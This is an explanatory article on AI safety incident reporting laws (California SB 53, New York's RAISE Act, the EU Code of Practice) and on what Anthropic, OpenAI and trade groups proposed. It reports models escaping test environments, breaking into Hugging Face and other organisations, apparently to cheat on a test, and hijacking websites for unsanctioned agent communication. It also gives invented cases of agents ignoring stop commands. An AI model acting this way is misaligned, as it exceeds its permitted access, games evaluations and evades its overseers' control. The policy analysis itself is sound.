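# What AI companies have said about who should report AI safety incidents

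## Who must report an AI safety incident, and who may?

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network or a model evading its developer's monitoring before anyone gets hurt. Governments have long collected reports of plane accidents, vehicle defects and bad reactions to vaccines, but the rules for AI are new. The American law at the center of the debate is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, four of the leading advanced AI developers, took most of their public positions on incident reporting either while legislators were drafting SB 53 or after a series of incidents in July 2026 led to calls for a stronger law.

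A reporting rule has to specify who must report, who may report, and who can see the reports. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A law can require a company to report without giving its customers an official way to do so, or it can let anyone submit a report but keep every submission secret. So a company that says it supports "incident reporting" has not yet committed itself to very much.

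### The case for hearing from both developers and users

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI bill, and then convened a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), devoted a chapter to adverse event reporting, a term from medicine. The group recommended legally requiring developers to report and giving the people who use their models a voluntary way to do so. It expected this combination to produce the most evidence.

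The argument for requiring developers to report is that they know more than anyone else about what their models can do and where they fail, and the group's history of the tobacco and oil industries is largely about companies that kept such knowledge quiet. There is also reason to hear from users, because developers do not see everything. In its chapter on which companies a law should cover, the group noted that a developer may have no information about a model's downstream effects, especially with an open model, which anyone can download and run. Even a company that hosts its own model sees mainly what the model wrote, and much less of what somebody then did with it.

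The group acknowledged that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, citing adverse vaccine reactions as an example. It also cited an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, billions of dollars over ten years, though it thought the benefits were probably larger. Because overly broad criteria make important reports hard to find among trivial ones, the group advised starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and widening it later. It accepted that governments could keep reports confidential to protect proprietary information, and suggested letting agencies share anonymized findings with other developers.

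The evidence for a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting is mostly analogy. CISA's web portal takes both kinds of report, and the group counted that as a success but gave no measure of how much the voluntary reports add. The analogy with aviation also has a gap that seems important, since a pilot knows what a near miss looks like, but a chatbot user may not realize that a regulator would want to hear about what just happened. The shorter the list of reportable events, the less likely the user is to guess correctly.

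### What a developer must report under SB 53

The duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. What they must report is a critical safety incident, and there are four kinds:

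- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

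"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere and risks from lawful federal activity.

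These definitions leave out a good deal, and deception of the developer is the only near miss they include. If a thief copies a model's weights but nobody has yet been physically harmed, the theft alone does not require the developer to report to the state. Legislators narrowed some categories to events that result in actual harm shortly before passage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the rogue AI hacks of July 2026 fell outside the law.

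The developer must report a qualifying event to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency, and not necessarily Cal OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour one, but it is unclear from the wording whether a developer that has notified the police must still report to Cal OES, so a cautious company would do both.

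Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold has the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for ignoring it.

Companies that build on someone else's model, such as a hospital, bank or start-up that rents access to a frontier model, generally have no duty to report because they did not train it. The law encourages developers of models below the computing threshold to report but does not require it.

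### What the public may report, and who reads it

Cal OES had to set up one mechanism for both frontier developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. A report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A developer can answer these questions easily, but a member of the public has to argue that the incident meets the legal definition and often won't know whether it was associated with internal use.

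Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page now links to a secure site where the public and developers can submit incident reports confidentially. The site also accepts the summaries that large frontier developers must submit, normally every three months, on catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The page gives no examples of a critical safety incident and refers visitors to the text of the bill.

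Cal OES must review incident reports from frontier developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. The only regular account of them is an annual report to the Legislature and the governor, first due on January 1, 2027. It will contain anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so its totals will leave out any reports from the public that Cal OES doesn't review.

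Critical safety incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, whoever filed them, so a journalist can't use the act to obtain one. The Legislature said the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may share reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The exemption covers only the state's copy, so it doesn't stop a user or developer from publishing their own account of what happened.

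Employees have a separate way to report. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain serious concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. The attorney general must produce a separate anonymized annual report on what they disclose.

Cal OES may designate a federal reporting standard as a substitute for California's if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Under this form of harmonization, a developer that declares it will follow the federal standard also satisfies California's. The federal standard need not require developers to send reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them.

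These terms may change. In September 2026, after the July incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His office also announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But a governor's order cannot amend a statute, so changing the reporting duty would take a new law.

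### One event, two reports

In an invented case, a warehouse company in Fresno runs its forklifts with an AI agent built on a frontier model. On March 1, 2027, the agent ignores a stop command, keeps driving and breaks a worker's leg. The shift supervisor sees it happen. On March 4, the model's developer finds the session in its logs and concludes that this was a loss of control.

SB 53 does not require the supervisor to report the incident, but she may report what she saw through the portal. Her employer may also report but doesn't have to, because it uses a frontier model but did not train one. Workplace safety law may separately require the employer to report the injury. The developer must report to Cal OES by March 19. If the same agent is still driving forklifts in other warehouses and could hurt someone at any moment, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

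Cal OES must review the developer's report but can choose whether to read the supervisor's, which could well describe the accident better. Neither report would be released in response to a public records request. The incident should be counted in an anonymous total in the report due in January 2028.

Suppose instead that the developer decides the customer had set up the stop command badly, and that the developer itself never lost control of anything. This is at least arguable, because the Legislature did not define "loss of control". The developer files nothing, so the supervisor's report is the only one, and Cal OES has no obligation to read it. California's public channel is therefore weakest when the developer does not report, which is when such a channel is most valuable.

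If the forklift had stopped a foot short of the worker, the event would still be an AI safety incident in the ordinary sense. But unless the agent had also been deceiving its developer in the way the law describes, the event would not be a critical safety incident. Nobody would have to report it, and the portal is not meant for such events.

### The European and New York rules

European rules cover more kinds of event and ask for more detail. The EU AI Act itself obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance, and its reporting terms are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign it report to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends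 on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. In Europe, companies must report stolen weights even if nobody is injured. They must also report a single death, which California counts only if it came from a loss of control, from tampering with or theft of the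 weights, or from a catastrophic risk.

The Code is less definite about everyone else. Signatories agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to help users, downstream developers (companies that modify or build on the model) and other third parties report incidents to the company or the authorities by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". This does not commit signatories to creating a channel. EU confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, and the signatories state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 has no such statement.

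New York's law is much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident, the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the same joint mechanism for developers and the public. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's. All of these reports are exempt from disclosure under New York's public records law. Fines rise to as much as $3 million for each violation after the first.

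The main difference is New York's shorter deadline, which gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. A developer that reports under a federal standard instead must still send New York the same reports at the same time. Because the definitions match, any developer whose model operates in both states will soon have three days to report an event to New York and fifteen days to report it to California.

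## What have Anthropic and OpenAI said about incident reporting?

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI had already asked Newsom to let developers comply by other means, and it called for a stricter law only after its own models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Both companies now want the law to require developers to report incidents, but neither company's own proposals for frontier AI include a way for the public to report them.

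### Anthropic's endorsement and its own proposals

Anthropic (2025) announced its support for the bill on September 8, 2025. It preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but said that AI was advancing too fast to wait for the federal government. It listed, as one of the bill's achievements, the requirement that large developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It argued that disclosure should be "mandatory, not optional" because, as models become more powerful, labs may be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals, and a law that binds all of them reduces that temptation.

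That argument applies especially to incident reports, because a company that discloses its own failures looks worse than a rival that doesn't. Anthropic also said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. It gave safety policies and the documents that accompany new models as examples, but didn't mention any existing practice of reporting incidents to a government.

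The announcement does not mention that members of the public could also report to the state, but a company summarizing a bill on its blog might easily skip a provision that requires nothing of it. Anthropic accepted a public channel by backing the bill, though this is little evidence of whether it wanted one. Anthropic suggested three improvements, on the computing threshold, detail about testing, and regulators' power to update the rules, and none of them concerned who reports incidents.

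In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it responds to safety incidents. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework is weak evidence of Anthropic's views, because SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. OpenAI has a similar compliance document that covers incident response.

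When Anthropic announced the framework, it praised SB 53 for addressing the need for incident reporting, but incident reporting was not among the five "core tenets" of its proposed federal transparency law. A federal law based only on those tenets would have left incident reporting to the states.

Six months later, Anthropic (2026) included incident reporting in its Advanced AI Framework. It proposed that developers report critical safety incidents to a designated federal agency within 15 days of discovering an incident, or of learning facts that would give them a reasonable belief that one had occurred. This reporting period would start earlier than California's, and the rule resembles New York's. The agency would share the reports, which would be exempt from public records laws, with other federal bodies and national laboratories. Developers that failed to report would face fines that increase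 with repeated violations and with global revenue.

Anthropic's proposal takes most of its definition of a critical safety incident from California's SB 53. The one significant change is that the theft of a model's weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The proposal would also cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, but only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report under SB 53 but would not have to under Anthropic's proposal.

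The framework would protect employees and contractors who report concerns to the agency, and create channels for developers to tell the agency and one another about attempts to copy their models. Its incident provisions include no channel for users or victims. This omission is somewhat more significant than it was in 2025, because Anthropic was now designing a system, and it kept SB 53's 15-day deadline and confidentiality but left out the mechanism for reports from the public. Still, it would be a stretch to conclude that Anthropic opposes a public portal, since the incident provisions are in a list of developers' obligations and the government would be responsible for running a portal.

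California's portal would probably survive under this plan. Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and only for functions that Congress expressly takes over. Those functions could include developers' reports, but a portal for the public places no requirements on developers.

### OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom

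On August 11, 2025, four weeks before Anthropic's endorsement, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to consider a frontier developer compliant with the state's requirements if it either signed "a parallel regulatory framework" like the EU Code of Practice or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He mentioned neither SB 53 nor incident reporting, so any account of how his request would have affected incident reports is an inference from its wording.

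Under Lehane's proposal, a developer that signed the EU Code would have had to report incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Code covers more kinds of incident than SB 53 does, but Lehane did not propose that California get copies of the reports. If a model hurt someone in California, Cal OES might have had to learn about it from the EU or the press.

A developer that chose the federal route might not have had to report incidents to anyone. The agreement Lehane described was with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Such an agreement need not require developers to report incidents. OpenAI had committed to letting CAISI evaluate models for capabilities relevant to national security and had announced that it would sign the EU Code, so it was in a position to qualify by both routes.

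SB 53 would still have required a state office to run the public channel, since developers play no part in it. In the forklift example, the supervisor could still have told Cal OES what she saw. But the developer would have had no duty to send its own account, and the state could not have penalized it for not sending one. If Newsom had vetoed the bill because of the letter, the public channel would not exist.

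nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a long critique of the letter, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" aimed at the core of SB 53. The wording gives some support to this. Lehane tied compliance to signing the Code, and a company can sign a code and then break it. Enforcement would then have been up to the EU, while California went on treating the company as compliant. An agreement with CAISI is voluntary, so a developer could also withdraw from it.

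Lehane argued that federal bodies can carry out tests that a state cannot, because they have access to sensitive information and national security expertise. He also argued that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. State legislatures had some 1,000 bills before them that year, and in a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a resulting patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It also wanted California to spare start-ups, because they cannot absorb compliance costs as large firms can.

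These reasons are much stronger for testing than for incident reporting. A state probably can't match the federal government at judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon. But a state doesn't need classified information to receive a short description of an accident, and sending the same report to a second government takes little extra work. Very few start-ups train models above SB 53's computing threshold.

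### When a federal rule can replace California's

SB 53 lets a federal standard replace its incident reporting rules, but on narrower terms than OpenAI requested. Under the clause, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, the substitute may be a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It must be as strict as California's rules and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

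California's law differs greatly from the letter. The EU Code cannot qualify because it isn't federal, and neither can a private agreement between a company and CAISI. A developer that signs up to the federal standard counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets that standard, and any failure to meet it violates California law. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, Cal OES must revoke the designation.

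OpenAI would still avoid the duplicate reporting it objects to, because the federal standard need not require any reports to go to California. The substitution applies only to developers, so Cal OES would have to keep its portal open to the public. Cal OES could then receive reports from the public but not from the developers, which know the most about incidents.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. OpenAI later backed New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, an Illinois law that also requires independent audits. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 15, 2026), Lehane named "reporting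 of serious safety incidents" as one of the core elements that states should agree on and warned them against "policy creep" beyond those elements.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) describes what the company wanted Congress to enact. Its only sentence on the duty to report incidents says that companies should report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", including dangerous behavior and unauthorized access to sensitive model weights. OpenAI also wanted to protect employees who report such incidents and to give developers legal certainty that they may share lessons from incidents with each other, but it proposed no role for the public.

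*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, found that the blueprint's reporting provision lacks a threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and a confidentiality rule. The threshold may be the hardest to set. Khan noted that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of what companies must report four years later.

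Khan also noted that requiring developers to report incidents in effect exempts open models, because their developers cannot observe the incidents. This is a good argument for a public reporting channel, though Khan did not draw that conclusion.

OpenAI wanted the federal framework to override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expected litigation over that phrase, and warned that Congress might override the state laws before the federal replacement was ready. Developers could then have no government to report incidents to for a time. The override might also end California's public portal, because the same statute creates both the portal and the developer's duty to report. Anthropic's narrower override carries less of this risk.

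### Why the July 2026 break-ins were not reportable

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on the test. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Anthropic's Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

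The Next Web reported that none of these incidents triggered SB 53. They clearly don't fit three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, and there was none. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing reported about the break-ins is close to that scale.

It is less clear whether this was the remaining kind of incident, deception of the developer. Escaping a test environment is a way around controls, but the California Legislature excluded behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reads the exclusion as covering tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion may not have applied.

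OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not the same as deceiving the developer, which is reasonable. It could also argue that the incident did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. That is harder to accept, because the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but this general statement does not settle how the definition applies here.

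It is unclear whether the companies' own proposals from June would have done better. Anthropic copied the deception clause from SB 53 almost word for word. OpenAI limited reporting to incidents with deployed models, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

The public therefore depended on what the companies chose to reveal. Details of the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI and from outside investigators it gave limited access to. According to Mission Local, the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately given what it knew and when. After Anthropic's disclosure, Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a federal AI safety bill, said "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", according to CFO Dive.

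Later disclosures gave her some support. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* described further incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Company officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without making it public. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in of its own on September 9.

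The Hugging Face case also shows why it matters who may report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, so the victim knew about the attack before the developer did. But Hugging Face could not have known why a model had attacked it or how the model had escaped. A government that wanted the full story early would have needed to hear from both companies. California's portal was of little help because it only accepts reports of critical safety incidents.

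### What OpenAI asked for after the break-ins

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team posted on LinkedIn that California should amend SB 53. Engadget quoted the team's central request, to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI used "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

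This would extend the law to the stage at which the July incidents happened. The monitoring requirement would help with reporting, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but the quoted request doesn't specify whom a developer must tell when it finds something.

Lehane (2026) partly filled this gap on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that OpenAI had advocated in California for requiring developers to give "prompt written notice to affected parties". They would have to give notice when, during development or evaluation, their model gets around another organization's security controls without authorization and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The developer would therefore have to notify Hugging Face, but not necessarily Cal OES.

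Such a rule would help victims. The owner of the German website, for instance, would probably have been entitled to a letter if the agents had bypassed the site's security. But the rule would not help the state see a pattern across several companies unless the victims passed their letters on. It would also miss some behavior that a regulator might want to know about. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned communication. Posting a message on an open website may not bypass any security control.

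In the same post, Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, including "clear incident-reporting rules". The rules would apply to the few well-funded labs that develop the most capable systems and would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier. He supported federal reporting requirements for serious incidents other than break-ins, but said that OpenAI was still working to define which incidents they should cover and what companies would have to do. OpenAI was also developing its own framework for reporting consequential misalignment incidents, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that violate human intent or the boundaries set for it. Lehane hoped the framework would inform federal policy.

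Lehane named no federal recipient and no deadline in days, so OpenAI's position in September was vaguer on these points than Anthropic's in June. But it was broader in that its notice rule covered break-ins during testing that injured nobody. The rules Lehane described would give users, researchers and other members of the public no way to report, and an organization attacked by a model would only receive a notice. In the meantime, he said, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", a marked change from his warning about policy creep eight weeks earlier. He endorsed four more California bills, including SB 1119 on children's use of chatbots.

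The reception was mixed. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, found the company's claim to have supported the law "a little funny" but welcomed the August request, The Next Web reported. He thinks it is useful for policymakers to hear from OpenAI that an unreleased model can do harm, because the idea is still new to them. Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could shield established companies from smaller competitors, who would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology, though he allowed that the protections might also be necessary. His objection is mostly about monitoring, which OpenAI says has been costly and has delayed its research, whereas notifying a company that a model has broken into its systems costs little by comparison.

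## What have Google, Meta and the trade associations asked for?

Trade associations made the most detailed industry objections to SB 53's reporting rules. They wanted developers to have a narrower reporting duty and more time to meet it, but they did not object in their letters to letting the public report incidents. Google and Meta spoke in more general terms. Google accepted a duty to report incidents when it signed the EU Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the Code and later called SB 53 "a positive step".

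### The associations' letter of July 2025

On July 12, 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and several technology trade groups wrote a letter opposing SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the letter in its analysis for a hearing four days later. Most of the letter is about which models the bill should cover and how much companies should have to publish, with a few short passages on incident reporting.

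The associations asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" for reporting, but didn't go through the triggers one by one. They complained that the bill relied on three overlapping terms ("catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability") and that the third covered things ordinary software can already do, such as assisting in a cyberattack. The complaint about vagueness was fair, because that version of the bill required developers to report any loss of control that damaged someone's property, without setting a minimum amount of damage or defining "loss of control". A developer might have had to report a coding agent that ignored an instruction and deleted a customer's files.

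They also argued that 15 days might be too short because "all facts may not be known within 15 days of discovery". But the developer only had to file a short report, which it could do before finishing an investigation. The greater risk was that a hasty report would turn out to be wrong, because the July bill banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and made no exception for honest mistakes. The associations wanted the ban to cover only false or misleading statements made intentionally, or at least recklessly. This request probably helped their case more than the complaint about the deadline, because a short deadline is much easier to accept if the law allows for honest mistakes.

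They wanted companies to be able to redact confidential or proprietary information beyond trade secrets and cybersecurity details. This would not have changed what the state learned about an incident, because the redaction clause applied to documents that developers publish, such as safety protocols, whereas incident reports go to the state.

The associations also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, which could have weakened the reporting duty considerably. If the 60 days started when the attorney general sent a notice, a developer could miss the 15-day deadline, wait until the attorney general learned about the incident from somebody else and sent the notice, and then file without paying a fine.

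### Incidents in a model that another company has changed

The associations' most substantial argument was that SB 53 would make developers report incidents involving downstream developers, which they called "infeasible for a developer who does not control the AI system involved".

CalChamber had made a similar argument in 2024 against SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. It said the bill's reporting rules would deter companies from releasing open models because the companies would have to monitor every downstream use. It also objected that one trigger covered "unsafe" behavior without defining the word.

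That August, *Floor Alert*, a flyer from the California Chamber of Commerce and other groups, compared SB 1047 to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine. This argument about liability works less well against a reporting rule, because an engine maker can tell a regulator that an engine has failed without guaranteeing every car that contains one. Legislators had dropped liability for catastrophic harm by the time they debated SB 53, so the associations had to argue about reporting alone.

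To see how far it holds, suppose a frontier developer releases a model for anyone to download. A start-up in Oakland retrains it on pharmacy records and sells it to clinics as an agent that runs their medicine cabinets. At one clinic, a nurse cancels an order, but the agent dispenses the drug anyway and the patient needs intensive care.

The original developer knows how it trained the model and may have seen the model ignore cancellations in testing, but it has no logs from the clinic and may never have heard of the start-up. The start-up knows what it changed and, if it runs the agent on its own servers, can see what the agent did. It probably can't tell whether the original model or its own retraining caused the fault. The nurse saw the agent ignore the cancellation but may not know whose model it was. The patient knows about the injury but may not know that an AI system was involved.

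The July bill didn't require the original developer to find this incident, though the associations were right that nobody could expect it to. The 15 days started when the developer discovered the incident, so a developer that never heard of it would not have broken the rule. Developers also had to describe how they would monitor for critical safety incidents only to the extent that they controlled the model. CalChamber itself described the duty in SB 1047 as also starting when a developer learned of an incident or of facts pointing to one. Such a rule gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, which is almost the opposite of the weakness the associations described.

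If the developer does find out about an accident, say from a news story or a lawsuit, it could report what it knows, and the report could be valuable. If three start-ups had similar accidents, the original developer would be well placed to notice that all three had used the same model. It remains unclear whether a heavily retrained model still counts as one of the developer's own frontier models under SB 53.

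In September the associations asked legislators to settle this by stating that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". In the clinic example, nobody would then have a duty to report under SB 53, because the original developer would be exempt and the start-up did not train a frontier model. The state would depend on the nurse, the patient or the start-up choosing to use the public channel. The associations wanted the bill to recognize the roles of downstream developers, but they didn't propose that downstream developers report instead.

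The associations also applied the argument to closed models, where it is weaker because a company that hosts its own model can usually check its side of a session after a customer complains.

### What legislators changed by September

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill again on September 11, after further amendments. The table compares the two versions, and its July column includes the changes the committee proposed that month.

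| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, or their alteration or theft | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer, outside a test of deception | Always reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
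| Model reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Dropped |
| Who must report | Developers above the computing threshold with over $100 million in revenue | All developers above the computing threshold |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| New facts after the first report | No provision | Developer may file an amended report |
| Reports from the public | Allowed, and the state may review them | Allowed, and the state may review them |
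| Time to correct a violation without a fine | 30 days for a first, minor violation | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

Most of these changes favored developers, but the duty to report expanded to more companies, and the period for correcting minor violations was removed. The public reporting channel remained, and only its recipient changed.

Limiting two categories to death or bodily injury also affected who is likely to notice a reportable incident first. A developer can discover from its own systems that someone has stolen a model's weights. If somebody later uses the stolen model to hurt people, the victims, a hospital or the police will probably know before the developer. The developer's duty to report therefore came to depend more on information held by outsiders, while the state still didn't have to read outsiders' reports.

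The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" but didn't say which opponent had won which change. Some changes closely match the July letter. The associations had objected that "catastrophic risk" covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and the September version kept only the single incident. They had suggested leaving out publicly available information and harms to which a model did not materially contribute, and the new version excluded both. It also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which brought the bill closer to the intent standard they wanted.

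So the letter plausibly had some influence on the definitions. But the larger change for incident reporting was to limit reportable incidents to those that cause death or injury, and the associations had not asked for that, at least in the letter. Other people were also involved in the drafting. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

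### The September letter and the public channel

CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology industry group, wrote again about the September version of the bill. They welcomed the recent improvements but said they would still oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

On incident reporting, they repeated their July point almost word for word, calling the requirements "inflexible" because a company might not know all the facts after 15 days. They did not mention that a developer could now amend its report, which addresses most of this objection. A developer could also argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it establishes that the event meets the definition, so the rule may already leave some time to investigate.

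They asked again for 60 days to correct violations and described the $1 million maximum penalty as a fine for "a possible paperwork error". They also criticized the bill for covering powerful models only if their developers had at least $500 million in annual revenue. The fines and several publication requirements did have that revenue threshold, but the duty to report incidents applied to every frontier developer.

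Neither letter, as the committee printed it, mentions the public channel. The associations read the bill closely enough to argue about the meaning of "knowingly", so they would probably have raised the channel if it had worried them much. Their silence is not enough to count as support, though, because the channel required nothing of their members.

The letters are also an incomplete record of the lobbying. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pact*, published that September, reported that companies and their allies were mostly complaining in the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author. The complaints it described were about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Someone may have privately objected to public reporting, but the article doesn't mention it.

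### The groups that opposed SB 53 outright

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 without offering to accept an amended version. The year before, both had signed a coalition letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The committee recorded the Leadership Group's opposition to SB 53 in both of its analyses but printed no letter from the group, so readers can infer little about the group's view of incident reporting from its opposition to the bill as a whole.

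Chamber of Progress explained its opposition to the bill in a letter that the committee printed in July. It criticized the definition of catastrophic risk, the safety protocols and the reports that developers would have to publish with new models, but not incident reporting. It also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the July version of the bill did not contain.

One of its main worries was that companies might be investigated over what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". By that standard, incident reporting should be one of the less objectionable parts of the bill, since most reportable incidents have already happened. But in September, one of the group's policy analysts complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). A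 fine for not reporting an incident fits that description, but if there were no fine, a company could hide a tangible harm without penalty.

### Google signed the EU Code and Meta refused

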